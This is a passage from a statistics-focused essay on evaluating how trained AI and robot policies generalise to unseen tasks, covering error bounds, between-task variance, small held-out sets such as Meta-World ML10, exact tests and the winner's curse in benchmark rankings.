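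The first term is the error on familiar data. The divergence $d(S,N)$ is the most that the rate of disagreement between any two available classifiers can change from one distribution to the other. The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the best single classifier, $h^*$, on both distributions.

The proof is short. On new data, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new data is at most $d(S,N)$ higher than on familiar data. On familiar data, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives

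$$\varepsilon_N(h) \le \varepsilon_N(h^*) + d(S,N) + \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$$

and the two errors of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$.

A reward model that ranks pairs is a classifier, so the bound applies to it directly. In the earlier example, the reward models that learned only quality or only length agree on every training pair and disagree on every pair from the new task, so the divergence is 100%. Quality alone ranks all pairs correctly, so $\lambda$ is zero. Both models' error on the new task is therefore bounded by 100%, even though the length model gets every pair wrong and the quality model gets none wrong.

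The last term, $\lambda$, is large when the annotators of two datasets follow conflicting preferences that the prompts don't state, because no single reward model can fit both datasets. In that case, neither more training data from the first dataset nor a better training method will help.

The bound rarely gives developers a usable number. Large neural networks can represent so many rules that some pair will usually agree on familiar data and disagree on new data, which pushes the divergence towards 100%. Calculating $\lambda$ requires labels from the new task, and developers who have those labels can measure the error directly. Miller and colleagues make a similar criticism of a simpler bound, in which the difference between two accuracies is at most the distance between the two distributions. If the seen and unseen tasks have no prompts in common, one standard distance (total variation)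 is at its maximum, and the bound allows any difference up to 100 points. The lines they found in practice were much more precise than such theory would suggest.

### When there is no drop

Equal scores on seen and unseen tasks are weak evidence of generalisation, because leakage or easy held-out tasks can also produce them. Suppose the starting model succeeds on 50% of attempts at the seen tasks and 78% at the unseen ones, and fine-tuning brings both to 80%. The gap is zero, but the transfer gain is only 2 points, compared with a gain of 30 points on the seen tasks.

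A grader that wrongly accepts failures can also hide a policy's drop on held-out tasks. If a policy scores 80% on both sets, but the grader accepts 40% of failures on the held-out tasks and makes no other mistakes, the true held-out rate is 0.40/0.60, or 67%. Developers who regrade attempts only after a disappointing result will miss the drop.

Scores near 100% leave little room for a difference to appear. In ARC Prize's table, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 both score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the three benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-3, they score 35% and 100%, though part of that difference may come from the test setup. Scores near zero also hide differences, since a policy that almost always fails on both training and held-out tasks can't show much of a gap between them. Held-out tasks are most informative when the starting model sometimes succeeds and a reference policy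 can do considerably better.

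## How few tasks are too few

Even a well-controlled comparison can mislead if it uses too few tasks. In the made-up experiment, the policy succeeds on 60% of its attempts at the five held-out tasks. Suppose it made 20 attempts at each, with success rates of 95%, 85%, 70%, 35% and 15%. The success rate on a sixth task could easily have fallen anywhere in that range, so the 60% depends heavily on which five tasks the developers happened to hold out.

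### Two sources of error

An average over tasks can be off because the developers drew unusually easy or hard tasks, or because the policy was lucky or unlucky on individual attempts. Let $\rho_i$ be the policy's true success rate on task $i$, and suppose that these rates have mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$ across all the tasks that the developers might have chosen. After $N$ trials, the measured rate $p_i$ still differs from $\rho_i$ by chance, with variance $\rho_i(1-\rho_i)/N$. The variance of a measured rate is therefore

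$$\operatorname{Var}(p_i) = \tau^2 + \frac{q}{N}, \qquad q = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(1-\rho)\big]$$

Averaging over $M$ independently chosen tasks divides this by $M$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{q}{MN}$$

More trials reduce the second term but never the first. Only more tasks reduce both.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the same formula and illustrates it by simulating 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, with the tasks' success rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average was 0.4825, with a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gives a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the correct value. Chance variation between runs of the same task contributed only about 0.020, so even an unlimited number of runs of these 20 tasks would have reduced the standard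 error to about 0.071.

### These five tasks, or tasks like them

The right margin of error depends on the claim. If developers care only about the five held-out tasks, $\tau^2$ drops out, because they have measured every task in question. If they want to know how the policy will do on other tasks of the same kind, the five are a sample and the spread between them matters. The variance of the five measured rates, in squared percentage points, is

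$$s^2 = \frac{35^2 + 25^2 + 10^2 + 25^2 + 45^2}{4} = 1150$$

This gives a standard deviation of 33.9 points, and a standard error of $33.9/\sqrt{5}$, or 15.2 points, for the average. The spread already includes luck on individual attempts, so no separate allowance is needed for it. For a 95% margin, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, because five values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

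| Calculation | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Average on these five tasks | 4 points | ±8 points |
| All 100 trials pooled as if from one task | 5 points | ±10 points |
| Average on tasks like these | 15 points | ±42 points |

The last interval runs from 18% to 102%. Its upper end exceeds 100% because the calculation uses a bell curve, which ignores that limit, but a more careful method would still leave most of the range plausible. The limited number of trials explains little of this uncertainty, since even unlimited trials on each of the five tasks would reduce the standard error only to about 14.6 points.

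In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised this kind of mistake, which he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers tested people on a limited set of words and drew conclusions about language in general, but their statistics allowed only for differences between people. The tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* explains that the words are also a sample of those the researchers could have used, so the statistics need to allow for differences between words too.

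In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found by simulation that tests ignoring one of the two sources of variation can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended. The running example is about as extreme. If the true standard error is 15.2 points, an interval of ±10 points misses the true average for tasks of this kind about half the time, instead of 5% of the time.

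Training the same policy again with a different random seed gives a different result, so seeds are a second kind of sample, in addition to tasks. A single statistical model has to include both sources of variation, because testing once across seeds and once across tasks isn't enough. Brain-imaging researchers have tried the equivalent with participants and stimuli, and *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that the two separate analyses still don't hold false positives to the intended rate.

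Even careful work can easily leave out the between-task term. Milletarì and Kundu compare a language-model agent before and after reinforcement learning on 104 banking-support tasks. The average gain is 14.5 points, with a reported standard error of 1.2. If that error included variation between tasks, the gains on individual tasks would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. If those gains followed a bell curve, about 12 of the 104 would be negative, but 28 tasks got worse. The reported error therefore seems to cover only chance variation between runs, so it suits a claim about those 104 tasks but is too small for a claim about banking support in general.

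The margin for "tasks like these" is also sound only if developers drew the tasks at random from the kind they have in mind. If they chose five tasks for being easy to simulate, the calculation can't correct for that.

### The gap and the number of tasks it needs

The generalisation gap inherits the error of both averages. If the policy's success rates on the 20 training tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the 20-point gap is

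$$\sqrt{\frac{1150}{5} + \frac{20^2}{20}} = \sqrt{230 + 20} \approx 16 \text{ points}$$

The 95% margin is about ±41 points, so the data are compatible with the policy doing anywhere from 61 points worse to 21 points better on unseen tasks than on training tasks. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the five held-out tasks, so measuring the training tasks more precisely would hardly reduce it.

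To estimate the average on unseen tasks to within 10 points, developers would need about

$$M \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 33.9}{10}\right)^2 \approx 45$$

held-out tasks. A 10-point margin on the gap itself would take roughly 200 or more, because the 20 training tasks alone contribute a standard error of 4.5 points.

Even the figure of 45 is rough, since it relies on a standard deviation estimated from only five tasks. A 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from about 20 points to past 50, the largest value possible for success rates. The number of tasks needed could therefore be anywhere from 16 to 96. A five-task pilot is useful for planning, but developers should expect to revise the plan once they have scored more tasks.

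With only two tasks, as in *RoboReward*'s real-robot test, the multiplier for a 95% margin is 12.7.

### Comparing two policies on the same tasks

Developers can learn far more from five tasks when they test two policies on the same ones, because an unusually hard task lowers both scores. Suppose the starting model's 35% average on the held-out tasks breaks down as follows:

| Held-out task | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
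|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80% | 45% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 35% |
| Fine-tuned policy | 95% | 85% | 70% | 35% | 15% | 60% |
| Gain (points) | 15 | 40 | 40 | 15 | 15 | 25 |

If the two rows came from different sets of tasks, the difference of 25 points would have a standard error of about 20. The gains on individual tasks vary much less, with a standard deviation of 13.7 points, so their average has a standard error of 6.1. The 95% margin is ±17 points, giving a range of 8 to 42 points for the transfer gain.

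The same five tasks therefore give reasonable evidence that fine-tuning helped on unseen tasks, but almost none about the size of the generalisation gap. Pairing can't help estimate the gap, because the seen and unseen tasks are different. Developers with only a few held-out tasks would do better to base their claim on the transfer gain.

### A published table with five unseen tasks

The same calculation can change how we interpret a published result. *Regularized Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Task Preference Alignment* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents CAMP, a method for training robot policies from preferences. CAMP learns a compact description of preferred behaviour for each task, then uses it to guide a diffusion model, which generates a course of action by gradually removing noise from random numbers.

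The diffusion model trained on ten Meta-World tasks and stayed frozen during the test on five others. For each new task, CAMP learned a new description from recordings of that task. The tasks were therefore unseen by the part that generates behaviour, but not by the part that learns preferences, so the test is closest to case 2. The main rivals, MTDiff and MT-IQL, had access to the simulator's true rewards. The table gives success rates in per cent:

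| Unseen task | MT-IQL | MTDiff | CAMP | CAMP's lead over MTDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button, with a wall in the way | 21.0 | 16.0 | 22.0 | 6.0 |
| Press a button from above, with a wall in the way | 33.0 | 72.0 | 66.8 | −5.2 |
| Press a handle | 60.0 | 36.7 | 76.8 | 40.1 |
| Press a handle from the side | 1.0 | 2.0 | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| Unplug a peg | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 | −1.1 |
| Average of the rows | 23.0 | 25.9 | 35.8 | 9.9 |
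| Average printed in the paper | 19.9 | 17.8 | 35.8 | 18.0 |

The printed averages for MTDiff and MT-IQL don't match the rows above them. MT-BC has a smaller mismatch, with a printed average of 12.4 against 12.8 calculated from the rows. Only CAMP's average matches. The printed averages put CAMP 18 points ahead of MTDiff, almost twice the 9.9-point lead calculated from the rows. The error could be in the rows instead, but only the rows allow a calculation by task.

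If they are correct, the lead of 9.9 points has a standard error of 8.0 and a 95% interval from −12 to 32. Most of the lead comes from the handle-pressing task, and without that task the average lead is 2.3 points. Some of the tasks are also similar, since two of the five involve buttons and two involve handles. Counting each related pair as one observation leaves three observations and widens the 95% margin from ±22 to ±36 points.

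The results on these five tasks can't establish that CAMP generalises better than MTDiff to new tasks. CAMP may still be the better method, because it did well while learning from preferences alone, and its results on the ten training tasks are separate evidence.

### The Meta-World test sets

Much of the research on unseen robot tasks uses test sets of five tasks. Meta-World's ML10 test trains on ten tasks and holds out five: closing a door, opening a drawer, pulling a lever, placing an object on a shelf and sweeping an object into a hole. ML45 trains on 45 tasks and holds out another five, which include both locking and unlocking a door. Training on 45 tasks instead of 10 may produce a better policy, but the test is no more precise because it still has only five tasks.

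Success rates on ML10's five test tasks can differ widely. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) tests MAML, a method for finding a starting point from which a policy can learn new tasks quickly. The policy succeeded on 42% of attempts at closing the door, 20% at sweeping, 4% at opening the drawer and none at the other two tasks. The average is 13.2%, but it would be 6% without the door-closing task. The paper suggests that the policy did well at closing the door because its training included opening one.

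Such differences can decide which method appears to be best. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) ranks seven methods on each ML10 test task, with 1 as the best rank, and averages the ranks over the course of training. Three of the methods have similar averages over the five tasks:

| Tasks included | GLiBRL | MAML | ECET |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 2.50 | **2.25** | 2.54 |
| Without sweeping | **2.01** | 2.27 | 2.83 |
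| Without closing the door | 2.75 | 2.26 | **2.08** |

MAML ranks first when all five tasks are counted together, but GLiBRL ranks first if the sweeping task is left out, and ECET ranks first if the door task is left out. Leaving out one task at a time takes a few minutes and shows readers whether a ranking depends on a single task.

Error bars in recent work often leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test tasks. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports 56.8% ± 2.4 on ML10's new tasks after a little training on them, about 8 points ahead of the strongest alternative. The ± is the standard deviation across evaluation seeds, so it does not show how much the result would vary with different tasks.

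*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) still used the two test sets in October 2026. Its agent was trained on the simulator's programmed rewards and has a memory that keeps learning during an attempt. The agent reached over 50% success on the held-out tasks, leading by up to 40 points, which Najar, Hasani and colleagues describe as evidence of generalisation to new task families. The shaded bands around their averages show one standard error over five training seeds.

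With five tasks, the 95% confidence interval for a 40-point average lead excludes zero if the leads on individual tasks have a standard deviation below about 32 points. CAMP's leads over MTDiff had a standard deviation of 18. Najar and colleagues could show whether their result meets this condition by publishing the lead on each task. An 8-point lead is much harder to establish, since the standard deviation would have to be below about 6.

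### What exact tests can show

The intervals so far assume that results follow a bell curve, which nobody can check with five values. An exact test avoids the assumption by counting possible outcomes. In a sign test, two equally good policies are each as likely as the other to win on any given task, like a coin toss. The probability that the same policy wins all five is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

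Even a perfect five wins out of five therefore misses the usual 5% threshold, while six out of six gives a p-value of 0.03. CAMP beats MT-IQL on all five tasks in the CAMP table, but its p-value can't be lower than 0.06, however large its lead. The fine-tuned policy in the running example also improved on every task. Its sign test gives 0.06 and a test that assumes a bell curve gives about 0.015, so the stronger result depends on that assumption.

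Tests with fewer tasks are weaker still. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* tested one set of policies on three unseen Meta-World tasks and another set on four, and both groups of tasks included closing a drawer. The 500 attempts at each task (100 for each of five seeds) are enough to measure success on that task precisely. But a sign test across tasks would give a p-value of 0.25 for a method that won on all three, and 0.125 for one that won on all four.

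The same limit applies to claims about what makes tasks transfer well. Suppose researchers rank four environments by description length and find that the ranking by transfer is identical. Four environments have 4! = 24 possible orders, so the probability of an identical or exactly reversed ranking by chance is 2/24, or 0.08. With five environments, it would be 0.017. The Meta-led study of agents inferred a pattern of this kind from four environments.

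The 5% threshold is a convention, so a probability of 0.06 is still some evidence. A large, consistent gain on five tasks also deserves more weight than a tiny one. The calculation is most useful before an experiment, when developers can still add a sixth task.

### The other ways to hold out five tasks

The developers in the made-up experiment had 25 tasks, and could have held out five of them in

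$$\binom{25}{5} = 53{,}130$$

ways. Each choice would have produced a somewhat different gap even before fine-tuning. If the starting model's success rates on the 25 tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between a random five and the other 20 has a standard deviation of

$$30\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{20}} = 15 \text{ points}$$

The starting model's 15-point gap, used earlier as a control for difficulty, is therefore an entirely ordinary result of a random draw.

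Developers can try several splits, training a new policy for each. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one draw, but the splits aren't independent experiments. Two random splits share 16 of their 20 training tasks on average, and 71% of the time they have at least one held-out task in common. If the gap varies between splits with a standard deviation of $s$, it is tempting to give the average of 100 splits a standard error of $s/10$. A common correction by Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio allows for the overlap:

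$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{5}{20}} \approx 0.51\,s$$

The corrected error is five times as large, and further splits can't bring it below $0.5\,s$. All the splits reuse the same 25 tasks.

A more efficient plan is to divide the 25 tasks into five groups of five and hold out each group once. This takes five training runs and produces a held-out score for every task. If those scores also had a standard deviation of 33.9 points, the margin for their average would be ±14 points instead of ±42. The true margin is probably somewhat wider because any two training sets share 15 tasks, so the scores are related. As with FLAN, the result applies to a training recipe rather than to one finished policy.

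### Resampling and hierarchical models

Bootstrapping is a popular way to get an interval without a formula. Developers resample their own results with replacement, recompute the average, and repeat this thousands of times. If the claim is about new tasks, they have to resample whole tasks. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, instead resample the test questions within each task and keep the tasks fixed, which suits a claim about the benchmark itself.

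Resampling whole tasks works poorly when there are only five. The held-out scores in the running example allow 126 different resamples, ignoring order. The middle 95% of their averages, weighted by how often each occurs, runs from 33% to 86%. This interval is much narrower than the earlier one, 18% to 102%, because resamples of a small set vary too little and can't include a task harder than the hardest one tested.

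Hierarchical models estimate each task's success rate together with how much the rates vary between tasks. They pull extreme results towards the average, most strongly for tasks with few trials. The data determine how strong this pull should be when there are dozens of tasks, but with only a handful it depends largely on the prior, which is the analyst's initial assumptions about likely values.

An example from Longjohn and colleagues shows how much a prior can affect a comparison between two models. The models answer questions from three tasks. Model A gets exactly half right on each. Model B does the same on the two large tasks, but gets 115 out of 200 on the small one. A bootstrap interval for A's accuracy minus B's runs from −5.9 to +1.0 points, which includes zero. The interval from their hierarchical model runs from −2.1 to −0.3 points, correctly indicating that B is better.

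However, the prior for B already assumed an accuracy of about 52.5%, compared with 50% for A, and carried as much weight as 4,000 questions per task. If B had answered exactly as many questions correctly as A, the same prior would have produced an interval of roughly −2.0 to −0.3 points, so the conclusion came almost entirely from the prior. Developers who use a hierarchical model on five tasks should repeat the analysis with a prior that treats both policies alike, and with several assumptions about the spread between tasks.

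### When more tasks don't help

The formula for $M$ tasks assumes that the tasks are independent, but tasks from one environment share an interface, a grader and often a style. Suppose success rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 points between task families and 27 points between tasks within a family. With $F$ families of $K$ tasks each, and enough trials to ignore luck, the standard error of the average is

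$$\sqrt{\frac{20^2}{F} + \frac{27^2}{FK}}$$

| 45 held-out tasks arranged as | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 3 families of 15 | 12.2 points |
| 9 families of 5 | 7.8 points |
| 45 families of 1 | 5.0 points |

Adding tasks to the same three families could never bring the error below 11.5 points. The estimate of 45 held-out tasks for a 10-point margin therefore applies only if the tasks are about as different from one another as the original five.

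Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied this problem using generalisability theory, a method from psychological testing that divides the variation in scores among its sources. They applied it to language-model agents on 22 benchmarks. A model's score depends on the tasks and also on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. For ranking models with $n_t$ tasks and $n_s$ scaffolds, they define reliability as

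$$\text{Reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{model}\times\text{task}}}{n_t} + \dfrac{V_{\text{model}\times\text{scaffold}}}{n_s} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{n_t\,n_s}}$$

Here $V_{\text{model}}$ measures consistent differences between models. The next two variances measure how far a model's advantage depends on the task and on the scaffold. A task that is equally hard for every model has no effect on the ranking, so its difficulty doesn't appear. The scaffold term remains even with unlimited tasks, so if $V_{\text{model}}$ and $V_{\text{model}\times\text{scaffold}}$ are equal and there are two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 0.67.

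Across the nine benchmarks in the main analysis, reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Testing on infinitely many similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10, and on the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. On the same benchmarks, reliability for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold was 0.94 to 0.99. Developers can therefore rely on a ranking of these combinations if they will deploy exactly the system they tested, but the same ranking would be poor evidence about the underlying models.

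Spreading tasks over more benchmarks helped more than adding tasks. For ranking models across many kinds of agent task, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.44 when all tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 when the same number is spread over nine. They also estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. These projections come from a fitted model and assume that every model is tested under the same balanced set of conditions. When checked against rankings on four other benchmarks, the pooled estimates matched better than simple averages did, with a mean Kendall's tau of 0.79 against 0.46, though three of those comparisons included only six or seven models.

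The study compares finished models and doesn't measure performance gaps between seen and unseen tasks, but its lesson also applies to choosing held-out tasks. Developers who can add ten more held-out tasks should look for new task families before adding variations on the tasks they already have.

### The winner's curse

Picking the best-scoring method makes small test sets more misleading, because luck inflates the winner's score, just as it inflates the score of the best of 20 checkpoints. This happens even when different teams develop the methods and nobody tunes on the test tasks. Suppose ten methods are equally good, and each one's score on a task varies independently around the common level with a standard deviation of 14 points. Over five tasks, each method's mean score has a standard error of 6.3 points, and the highest of the ten means will exceed the common level by nearly 10 points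 on average.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation for 14 language-model benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the excess to the full number of tasks. The two largest corrections were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks:

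| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Estimated inflation of the top score | Models in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 3.9 points | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline, customer service | 50 | 7 | 3.1 points | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software engineering | 500 | 173 | 0.9 points | 13 |
| WildBench, requests from real users | 988 | 63 | 0.1 points | 2 |

The leading group contains the models whose likely ranks overlap too much to tell the models apart. On SWE-bench Verified, the top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points.

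To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, picked the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. Over 200 splits per benchmark, the winner's average error was 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after. The splits required no retraining, so repeating them took little compute. However, they reuse the same tasks, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of tasks.

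Inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. If the same rule held for very small test sets, which is doubtful, the 3.1 points of inflation on Tau2 Airline would become almost 10 points with five tasks.

Larger benchmarks don't always separate models with similar scores either. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 software tasks, with five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 100 tasks, a 3.6-point lead is significant at the 5% level only if the per-task differences between the two models' scores have a standard deviation below about 18 points. The tasks were also chosen because they were hard for current models, so neither score estimates success on ordinary software work.

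Researchers have compared methods on the same five ML10 tasks since 2019, and each new method has been another chance for a lucky result to become the best published score. Scoring the leading method once on fresh tasks would remove that bias. But with only five fresh tasks, the new average could again have a margin of error of tens of points.
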